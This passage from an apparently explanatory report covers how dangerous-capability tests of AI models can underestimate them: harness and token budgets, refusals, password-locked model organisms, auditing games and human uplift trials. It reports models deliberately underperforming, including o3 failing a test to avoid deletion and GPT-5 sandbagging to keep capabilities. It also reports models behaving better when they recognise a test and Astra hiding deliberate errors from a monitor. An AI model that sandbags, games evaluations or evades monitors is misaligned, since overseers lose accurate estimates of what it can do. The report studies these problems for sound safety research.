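Problems with the harness are easier to miss. Many cyber tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attacker must complete a long series of steps. A model working on a range produces more text than it can take in at once, so it may lose track of a password or a network map that it found hours earlier. Some harnesses prevent this through compaction, which condenses the record so far while keeping what the task requires. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges with compaction. Testers whose harness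 lacked this feature would have underestimated the model and could not have known it from the score.

METR runs all the models in a batch of time-horizon estimates with the same small set of harnesses, so that differences in the results reflect the models. This is a good way to compare models but a weaker basis for saying what a model cannot do, because a harness that suits many models reasonably well may not bring out the best in any of them. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run its models in its Codex harness at least once.

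The size of the budget can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied how many tokens (short pieces of text) models could read and write on its cyber ranges. OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest limit AISI tried.

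A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do. Any run that succeeds within 100 million tokens would also have succeeded under a limit of 200 million, so a higher limit should not reduce the success rate, unless the model is told the limit and works differently because of it. The rate could well go up, since some runs that hit the limit may have been close to succeeding. If the curve had levelled off, testers would have some reason to think that more tokens wouldn't help, but only with that harness. OpenAI therefore recommends that when a score is still rising, testers describe it as performance under a given harness and budget.

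OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model could not solve a cyber range simulating an industrial control system. AISI's limit for cyber ranges was 100 million tokens, and performance across its tests kept improving up to the limits. The failure supports the claim that GPT-5.5 did not solve this range within that budget, but it is weak evidence that a well-funded attacker using the same model would also fail.

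A low success rate can also hide a practical danger. Suppose a run costs $500 and the model succeeds in 2% of runs. Ten runs will probably all fail, and the testers may report a success rate of zero. But the expected cost of one success is $25,000, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

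Two sets of tests on Astra had very different results. Irregular, a security company, ran the model on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model succeeded in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, where the company's own experts gave it its highest reasoning setting, up to 64 helper agents and many hours of running time. The targets were different, so neither result refutes the other. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's results might have concluded that the model couldn't break into hardened targets. Stopping OpenAI's browser test after a day would also have led to a recorded failure.

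### Refusals and other spoiled attempts

A model may also fail a test because it declines to answer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and questions about dangerous capabilities resemble such requests. Refusals can therefore make scores lowest on the topics where accuracy matters most.

The treatment of refusals decided whether Astra passed a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, which had a threshold of 80%. The model first scored 63% (38 correct answers). When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90% (54 answers). Leaving refusals out, as SecureBio does, would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%.

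Counting refusals as successes almost certainly overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. But this makes the adjustment useful for testing a claim that a capability is absent. If a model stays below the threshold even with full credit for every refusal, refusals can't explain why it fell short. This happened on another of OpenAI's laboratory tests, where Astra scored 41% before the adjustment and 45% after it, against a threshold of 54%.

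Testers can avoid the problem more directly by using a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer without the usual refusals. OpenAI did this for the Critical biology tests. On a test of predicting how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, both far below the threshold of 0.75, so refusals probably don't explain that failure. However, the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on the protein-function test, 0.35 against 0.40. Because the two versions were trained differently, testers should run both and use the higher score, as OpenAI did.

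A broken task can also make a capable model fail, and a strange pattern of scores is sometimes the first sign that a task is broken. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero, although the less advanced GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra may really be worse at this task, but the drop is odd enough that it would be unwise to treat the zero as a measurement of its ability.

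Testers learn more from a failure when they study how it happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model lacks the capabilities that would help people make novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on specific weaknesses. It had already judged several of them disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 still had them. Weaknesses that persist across models and many different tests are better evidence that a capability is absent than a low score is, because a small budget or a single broken task is unlikely to produce them repeatedly. But the argument assumes that the model was trying and that no better harness could compensate for the weaknesses.

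### Deliberate failure and evaluation awareness

Some models have failed tests on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note told o3 that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. According to *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 also underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal.

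Sandbagging of this kind usually requires evaluation awareness, which can be treated as a source of bias, meaning a consistent difference between how a model performs in a test and how it would perform in use. Adding questions reduces random error but not bias, because a model that recognises one question as a test will probably recognise the others too.

Evaluation awareness lowers a capability score only if the model recognises the test, has some reason to do badly, and acts on that reason. Recognition alone is not enough. Students know when they are taking an exam, and most of them still try their best. In tests of behaviour, the concern is that the model will recognise the test and act more honestly or cooperatively than usual.

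Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving it context indicating that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its capabilities or block its release. On one set of questions, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It scored 100% on both versions of a second set. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

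But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working on an answer. In the set with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the incentive contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). None of the counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive, did. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a "sandbagging/deception eval".

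GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored highly either because it had no inclination to sandbag or because it realised that Apollo was checking for sandbagging and answered honestly. In the second case, it might still sandbag on an ordinary capability test that looked less like such a check.

The figures count somewhat against the second explanation. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would still have been right in more than 99% of them. So it also answered honestly when it showed little sign of suspicion. This argument works only if most of the model's suspicions appear in its reasoning traces, which is doubtful. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

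Visible signs of awareness have become more common since then. When Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage, it found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo thought that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card for its November models, quotes the company as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in these models than in GPT-6 Astra. Such rates are comparable only within one set of tests at one reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 alone has rates of 22.1%, 27.7% and 52% from different sets of samples.

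### Recognising a test and acting on it

OpenAI tries to separate the two by having another model classify the tested model's reasoning traces. It calls any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" only when the model appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI acknowledges that this classification cannot establish causes, since a model may mention the grader and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

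An experiment can provide better evidence by changing what the model knows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and varied whether a line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

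The author spent only a few days on this research and calls it tentative. The research also measured cheating, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 would hide a dangerous capability. But it suggests that testers shouldn't assume awareness of being tested is harmless just because it didn't affect earlier models. The same design would work for capability tests. Testers could give a model the same questions with and without a statement that they belong to a dangerous-capability test, and compare the scores. Equal scores wouldn't rule out an effect of awareness, because the model might have recognised the test without being told.

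### Elicitation by further training

Testers can address both weak elicitation and sandbagging by training the model on the kind of task it failed. They show it worked solutions or reward it for correct answers until its score stops rising. This makes sandbagging harder to sustain, because the training penalises every deliberately wrong answer. If the score jumps after only a few examples, the model probably had the ability already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. After long training, it is much harder to tell whether the testers revealed an ability or created one.

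Barnett and Thiergart object that this approach fails for abilities beyond those of humans, because nobody can supply examples of solutions that no human has found. The objection is strongest in biology, where checking a new idea may require months of laboratory work. In cyber, a program can quickly confirm that an attack worked and reward the model for it, even if no human knew the method. But rewards only reinforce what a model tries, so a model that never makes a serious attempt gets no reward. Experiments on models with known hidden abilities can show how often further training brings them out.

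Further training does strengthen the case for absence when the concern is misuse. Testers only have to draw out more than an attacker could, and they may have helpful-only models that they can train, while the public has only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart accept that the second premise may be defensible for this reason, at least against amateurs. A government with specialist staff would be harder to outdo, and anyone who stole the weights would have much the same advantages as the testers. If the concern is a model acting on its own, human skill at elicitation doesn't limit what it can do, because it might use abilities that nobody had managed to draw out.

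### Margins below the threshold

Developers can also allow for under-elicitation by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. If the threshold is a score of 60%, for example, they might add safeguards at 40%. This would protect them against a modest elicitation gap, even if they don't know exactly what caused it.

It is hard to choose how large the margin should be. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with a new harness, which is more than most margins would have allowed for. Barnett and Thiergart also question whether warning signs will appear first. The early ability and the dangerous one could arise together, or a better elicitation method could improve both at once. Developers could base their margins on how much the scores of earlier models rose in the year after release, although a new kind of harness might still cause a larger jump.

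Margins are least useful against sandbagging, because a model that can control its score can score below the lower limit as easily as below the threshold.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, testers can try to make the test look like ordinary use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has started building scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure. The company acknowledges that its measures of whether a model recognises a test are imperfect, so it can't be sure how well this works.

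OpenAI has tried something similar with 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. It kept each conversation as it was, had Astra produce the next turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of Astra's tools. A judge model asked to pick out the real continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI compared the two models' misbehaviour again without the cases in which either showed awareness, and Astra still did better.

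Doing this for dangerous capabilities would be much harder. OpenAI had plenty of real coding tasks to copy, but developers have no comparable stock of real weapons projects. A question about a dangerous pathogen may also look like a test because of its subject, however natural the setting. If the model does respond as if the setting is real, it may refuse because the request appears to come from a real attacker. Testers can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, but that isn't the model the public will use.

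### Reading the model's reasoning

The remaining option is to look for signs of deliberate failure, or sandbagging, in the reasoning traces. O'Brien notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such traces. Anthropic, for instance, checked 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects to relying on a model's stated reasoning, and more recent evidence supports him.

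OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read their reasoning on the questions they had answered correctly under normal conditions but now got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors, but less than 11% of Astra's. On software engineering tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

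This result makes clean reasoning traces weak evidence of an honest attempt. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it would sandbag by choice. OpenAI found some reassurance in a separate experiment, where Astra could not hide the reasoning it needed for difficult mathematics. But this helps little with sandbagging, because failing a task takes far less reasoning than completing it. The company concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

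## Models built with a known capability

OpenAI could count the deliberate errors that its monitor missed because it had told Astra to make them. Similarly, when testers can't determine what a model is capable of, they can build one with a known capability and check whether the test measures it correctly.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a model known to have the capability that a test is meant to detect, and a negative control is a model known to lack it. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample known to contain a virus alongside one known to be free of it. If the first comes out negative, something is wrong with the test.

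Most controls in AI research are model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known trait so they can test methods of detecting it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for species that are harder to study.

With enough controls, testers can calculate a test's sensitivity and specificity, which they can't get from ordinary models. Suppose a test flags 30 of 40 positive controls and 4 of 40 negative ones. Its sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its specificity is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Testers need both groups because a test that flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity, and only the negative controls would show that it was useless.

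An auditing game applies the same idea to a whole investigation. One team prepares a set of models, some with a planted trait, and another team has to work out which ones have it. As in a real audit, the result depends on the auditors' judgement as well as their tools.

Nobody can build a positive control for an ability that no model has yet, so OpenAI had nothing to try its Critical biology tests on. Researchers can instead hide an ability that a model already has and test whether a method can find it. This doesn't show whether a set of biology questions would detect a new ability.

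### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a way to hide a model's capability while still being able to demonstrate it. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password serves as the ground truth, and testers are judged by how much of that score they can recover without the password.

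Ordinary prompts produced only the weaker performance, as intended. But the researchers had made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompting, so they considered these models poorly suited to comparing prompting methods.

Further training worked much better. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also tended to recover hidden ability in others, even when they had different passwords.

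The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on demonstrations from a mediocre model often left the locked model well below its real ability, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakened the conclusions anyone could draw from such a test.

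Rewarding correct answers without showing the model any demonstrations recovered most of the hidden coding ability. This method worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were rarely correct solutions to reward.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), followed with locked models built to be harder to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), reports that further training could still bring out these models' abilities. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the tougher models.

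### The sandbagging game of December 2025

In both of those studies, testers tried to recover an ability they knew was there. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether testers could tell which models were hiding an ability.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five sets of tasks, covering reasoning, coding, science questions, simple hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. Two of the models were sandbaggers, trained to imitate a weaker model unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on almost everything, and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three models were benign, though two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument, that the red team hoped would look suspicious.

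The rules guarded against errors in the reference labels. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one set of tasks, which proved that it still had the ability. A model did not qualify as benign if it had lost more than 5 points in training, because a larger loss might have meant that it was also hiding an ability.

A blue team of similar size then investigated the five models without knowing how they had been made. It could compare them with a small model it knew was benign, but not with one another. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

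In the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception from a model's internal activity. In the second phase, which took 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
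| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have classified three correctly by calling every model benign. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models, and it sandbagged more broadly than the other.

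Transcripts were little help with Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Prompting was misleading because unrelated prompts sometimes raised benign models' scores as much as sandbaggers' scores. The probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

Yew was a copy of the small benign model that the blue team had been given for comparison, with extra layers added that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked like sandbagging.

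### One demonstration and the false alarms

The breakthrough in the second phase came from training a model on one correct answer to a task from the test. This training sharply raised Cedar's scores, and the blue team changed its mind about Cedar. Oak escaped detection because the blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers later gave Oak the same kind of training, its score on those challenges rose by about 35 points.

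Training on a single demonstration restored both sandbaggers to full performance on the tasks where they had been underperforming. But it also raised the scores of some benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team still believed it was a sandbagger. The small comparison model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

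A rise in score can therefore have at least three causes. The model may have been sandbagging, the testers may have failed to bring out an honest model's full ability, or the training may have taught the model how to beat that test. Even Oak's result is ambiguous. Its password raised its score by only 13 points, so either the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do or the training taught it something new.

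A developer deciding on safeguards often doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging or merely under-elicited, because in both cases the higher score is the better estimate of its ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the tasks in dangerous-capability tests whenever practical, without first deciding which models are sandbagging. The cause still matters for other decisions, because a model that underperforms on purpose needs a very different response from one that was given a poor prompt.

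The method also requires a good demonstration of the task being tested. Training on other tasks revealed Cedar's capability but didn't raise Oak's hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, didn't work on either model.

### How much five models can tell us

Treated as a measurement, the second phase gives a sensitivity of 1 out of 2 (95% confidence interval about 1% to 99%) and a specificity of 1 out of 3 (about 1% to 91%). Taylor and colleagues accept that their game can't provide error rates. They also couldn't repeat it with the same people, who by then knew the answers.

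Good results from a handful of models would also have been weak evidence. If a method detected five out of five sandbagging models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 48%. The method would have to detect 36 out of 36 for the lower bound to reach 90%.

Those 36 would also have to be reasonably independent, and model organisms often aren't. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 sandbagging organisms, a big improvement on two. It tests each one both with the lock active and while the model is answering honestly, so every organism serves as its own negative control. But all 48 come from three small base models, many repeat the same recipe, and the main tests are multiple-choice science questions. A method that works on one organism will probably work on others from the same base model or recipe, so the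 effective sample size is much smaller than 48.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of repetition by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which keeps no memory between attempts. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. These are habits rather than dangerous capabilities, but the benchmark shows how much audit results depend on how researchers plant a trait.

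The agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over the sets of auditing tools. Both groups covered the same 14 behaviours. The easy models had learned the behaviours from documents describing them and had weaker training against confessing, while the hard models had learned from example conversations and had stronger training. Tools that helped with the easy models often made the agent worse on the hard ones, where no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

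A single figure for an auditing method's sensitivity therefore means little without a description of the controls used to measure it. In addition, every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The agent gets ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so the success rate does not measure how often it would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a model that has none.

A newer method has had modest success with the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With the add-on, 33.0% of the two models' responses described the model as sandbagging in some way, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbaggers. This is a real difference where the earlier methods had struggled, but the add-on didn't identify what either model was doing, and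 the result comes from only two sandbaggers.

### From planted traits to natural ones

Running a test on model organisms, however many, shows only how well it finds planted traits. A developer wants to know whether the test would find a trait that arose during ordinary training, and there are reasons to think such a trait could be either harder or easier to find than a planted one.

Natural traits are likely to be harder to detect, mainly because deliberately training a trait into a model leaves traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the models they came from. They could identify what each had been trained to do, even while it was processing unrelated text. They consider these signals artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many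 aims and spreads its effects more widely. An auditing tool might therefore do well on model organisms by detecting recent, narrow training, but miss a trait that developed gradually. The harmless quirks in the sandbagging game partly guarded against this, because they meant that a benign model could show signs of extra training too.

A password lock is also a simple mechanism. A natural tendency to underperform might depend on the situation in complicated ways, or the model might resist attempts to remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with tiny models trained from scratch with the lock in place. These took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training. The amount was still small, which is somewhat reassuring, but the task was a toy one.

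Shenoy and colleagues found a similar effect with their add-on. Models reported a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when researchers had introduced it after training the add-on, but in 8% to 10% when it was already in the base model. Both behaviours were planted, so the comparison is between later and earlier behaviours rather than planted and natural ones. However, a trait that arose in a developer's own training would also already be in the base model.

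Taylor and colleagues point out, however, that their red team trained the models directly to underperform. Cedar didn't have to work out when to fail or how to make its failures convincing. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might have to think this through in text that a monitor could read. In a practice round before the main game, the red team made two sandbaggers by copying the behaviour of a model told to underperform, and some of the sandbaggers' mistakes were obviously intentional. The blue team caught one of them and accused no benign models.

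This argument is weaker for newer models, since Astra, when told to, hid most of its deliberate errors from OpenAI's monitor. If a model can sandbag while leaving little trace in its reasoning, the planted cases may not be so unfairly difficult.

These differences don't all bias the detection rate in the same direction, and nobody knows how large they are, so testers can't correct for them by lowering the rate by a fixed amount. They can look for natural cases to use as controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of the model to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily than one that doesn't.

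The study first tested five planted behaviours, each with a matched control. Ten ways of prompting the models failed to distinguish those with a planted behaviour from their controls, but limited training succeeded. The next test used Qwen3.6, an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable parameters, Qwen3.6 showed the behaviour at 64% of the level produced by unrestricted training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had looked for and not found.

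The result is encouraging, and the field needs more evidence of this kind. But the evidence for the natural negative controls is a search that found nothing, which again means inferring absence from a failed test. Natural positive controls have a related bias, since they include only traits that somebody has already found. Kane and colleagues haven't established the method's error rates, and an auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before using the method.

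Methods can also look better than they are because test data are tidier than real problems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined ways of getting true answers from models on questions too hard for people to check. No method performed reliably well when the test data included features of real tasks, such as distracting patterns, very uneven mixtures of true and false examples, and questions with no definite answer. Results from model organisms tested on clean benchmarks may be inflated for the same reason, although the paper did not study sandbagging.

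### Auditors who know what to expect

The auditors in these experiments know that somebody has probably planted a behaviour in the model. The agent in AuditBench is told to find it. The blue team in the sandbagging experiment knew it was playing a game, and its scoring rule rewarded confident accusations, so Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated its probabilities.

In an ordinary audit before a release, the auditors may never have seen a sandbagging model and may expect to find nothing. They might give up sooner, or explain away a strange result that the blue team in an auditing game would have pursued. They would probably also be less likely to conclude that a model is sandbagging when it isn't. Results from a game could therefore overstate how often real auditors would catch a sandbagging model and understate how often they would clear one that isn't sandbagging.

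Developers could reduce this difference by including unannounced controls in routine audits. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. Most audits would have to contain no planted model, or the auditors would soon learn to expect one. The method would be expensive, and collecting enough cases for a useful estimate would take a long time.

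### What an imperfect control is good for

Model organisms can be useful even though they differ from natural cases. If a developer claims that its auditors would notice any sandbagging model by reading transcripts, Cedar is a counterexample, whether or not a natural sandbagger would resemble it. Cedar is also an example of a real threat, since a dishonest developer could train a model the same way to get it past outside testers.

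A control is most informative when the test fails on it. If a method can't find a trait that researchers have planted and verified, its clean results deserve little weight until someone shows that natural cases are easier to find. A method that succeeds has met a minimum requirement, and testers can use its detection rate, as an uncertain estimate, to calculate how much weight to give a clean result.

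The most useful control would be a locked version of the model under test, run with the same tasks, harness and budget. Developers have the access to build one. Several different locks would be better than one, because AuditBench's results varied so much with the training. If the auditors missed the capability in the locked version, the developer would know not to rely on their failure to find anything in the original.

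## Human trials as a test of real-world effect

A good control can show that a test detects what a model can do, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns what novices could do with the model's help. The most direct way to measure that help is to give some novices a model, give others only the internet, and count how many in each group succeed.

### Uplift and surrogate endpoints

In a trial like this, uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. It reflects the effect of the model only if the groups are otherwise alike. If people could choose their group, the more technically minded might pick the model, and they might have outperformed the others even without it. Random assignment prevents this, though the groups will still differ a little by chance. Researchers can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

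Researchers report uplift in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose 30 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each group, so it is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.7.

Most dangerous-capability tests involve no human users. In medical terms, a benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes. A surrogate is useful only if changes in it predict changes in the real outcome, and a plausible connection between the two isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more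 likely to die. A randomised trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that patients who took them were more likely to die than those who didn't.

To validate a benchmark against human trials, researchers would need to measure how much several models with different scores each helped people in a laboratory, then check whether the higher-scoring models helped more. One large trial provides only one data point for this comparison. Better benchmarks still need this check. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for example, tests how well models plan a common type of laboratory work, partly with a simulator. The paper acknowledges that the simulator can't capture every variation in materials and handling, and that the benchmark doesn't directly measure whether models improve results at the bench.

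A medical study suggests that AI benchmarks can overstate how much a model helps people in practice. *Study: AI chatbots may give unsafe medical advice*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a randomised study in which nearly 1,300 people assessed medical scenarios and decided what to do next. The models did well on tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on online searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and the models mixed good recommendations with bad ones.

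### Novices with models at a computer

In February 2026, two studies of biology novices reached apparently opposite results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people at a computer on eight benchmarks and gave them plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest task. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

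Ten people, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with programming experience did the coding tasks. Most of them did one task each, in a randomly assigned condition.

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a very large effect, although much of it depends on the work of ten people.

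On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and an average of about 22% for virologists. However, the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the results don't show that a novice with a model would beat a virologist given the same time.

Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices evidently failed to ask for the right help or overruled the model when it was correct.

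The models gave no advantage on one task, a long exercise in virology design. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped most with finding it. They had also left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

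This study still measured novices' answers on a benchmark, so it can't show how the same people would perform in a lab.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial over eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

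Smaller laboratory studies came first. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology task with either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. Groups this small can't establish an effect unless it is very large. With five people in each group, a result of four successes against one would have a p-value of about 0.2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A pilot is more useful for testing whether the tasks are workable and estimating how often people succeed.

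In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models and the internet and 76 to a group with only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 on written questions, 47 on coding tasks | 153 |
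| Assignment | The 10 alternated between conditions; the 47 each had one randomly assigned condition | Random, by an independent statistician |
| Longest involvement | 13 hours on one task | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Outcome | Accuracy on benchmark tasks | Completion of three core laboratory tasks |
| Did participants know their condition? | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding of researchers | Those collecting the data did not have most of the answers | Those assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them |
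| Result with models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Result without models | About 5% | 6.6% |

Twenty-five participants left the laboratory trial early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the group with models and 12 from the other. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in the main analysis. This is the safer choice, because leaving out dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if models helped struggling participants stay, more weak participants would finish in the group with models than in the other.

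The choice of which participants to count made a difference for cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059), which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second result meets the standard but is open to this bias, and Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would show an effect by luck.

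### How large an effect the trial could have missed

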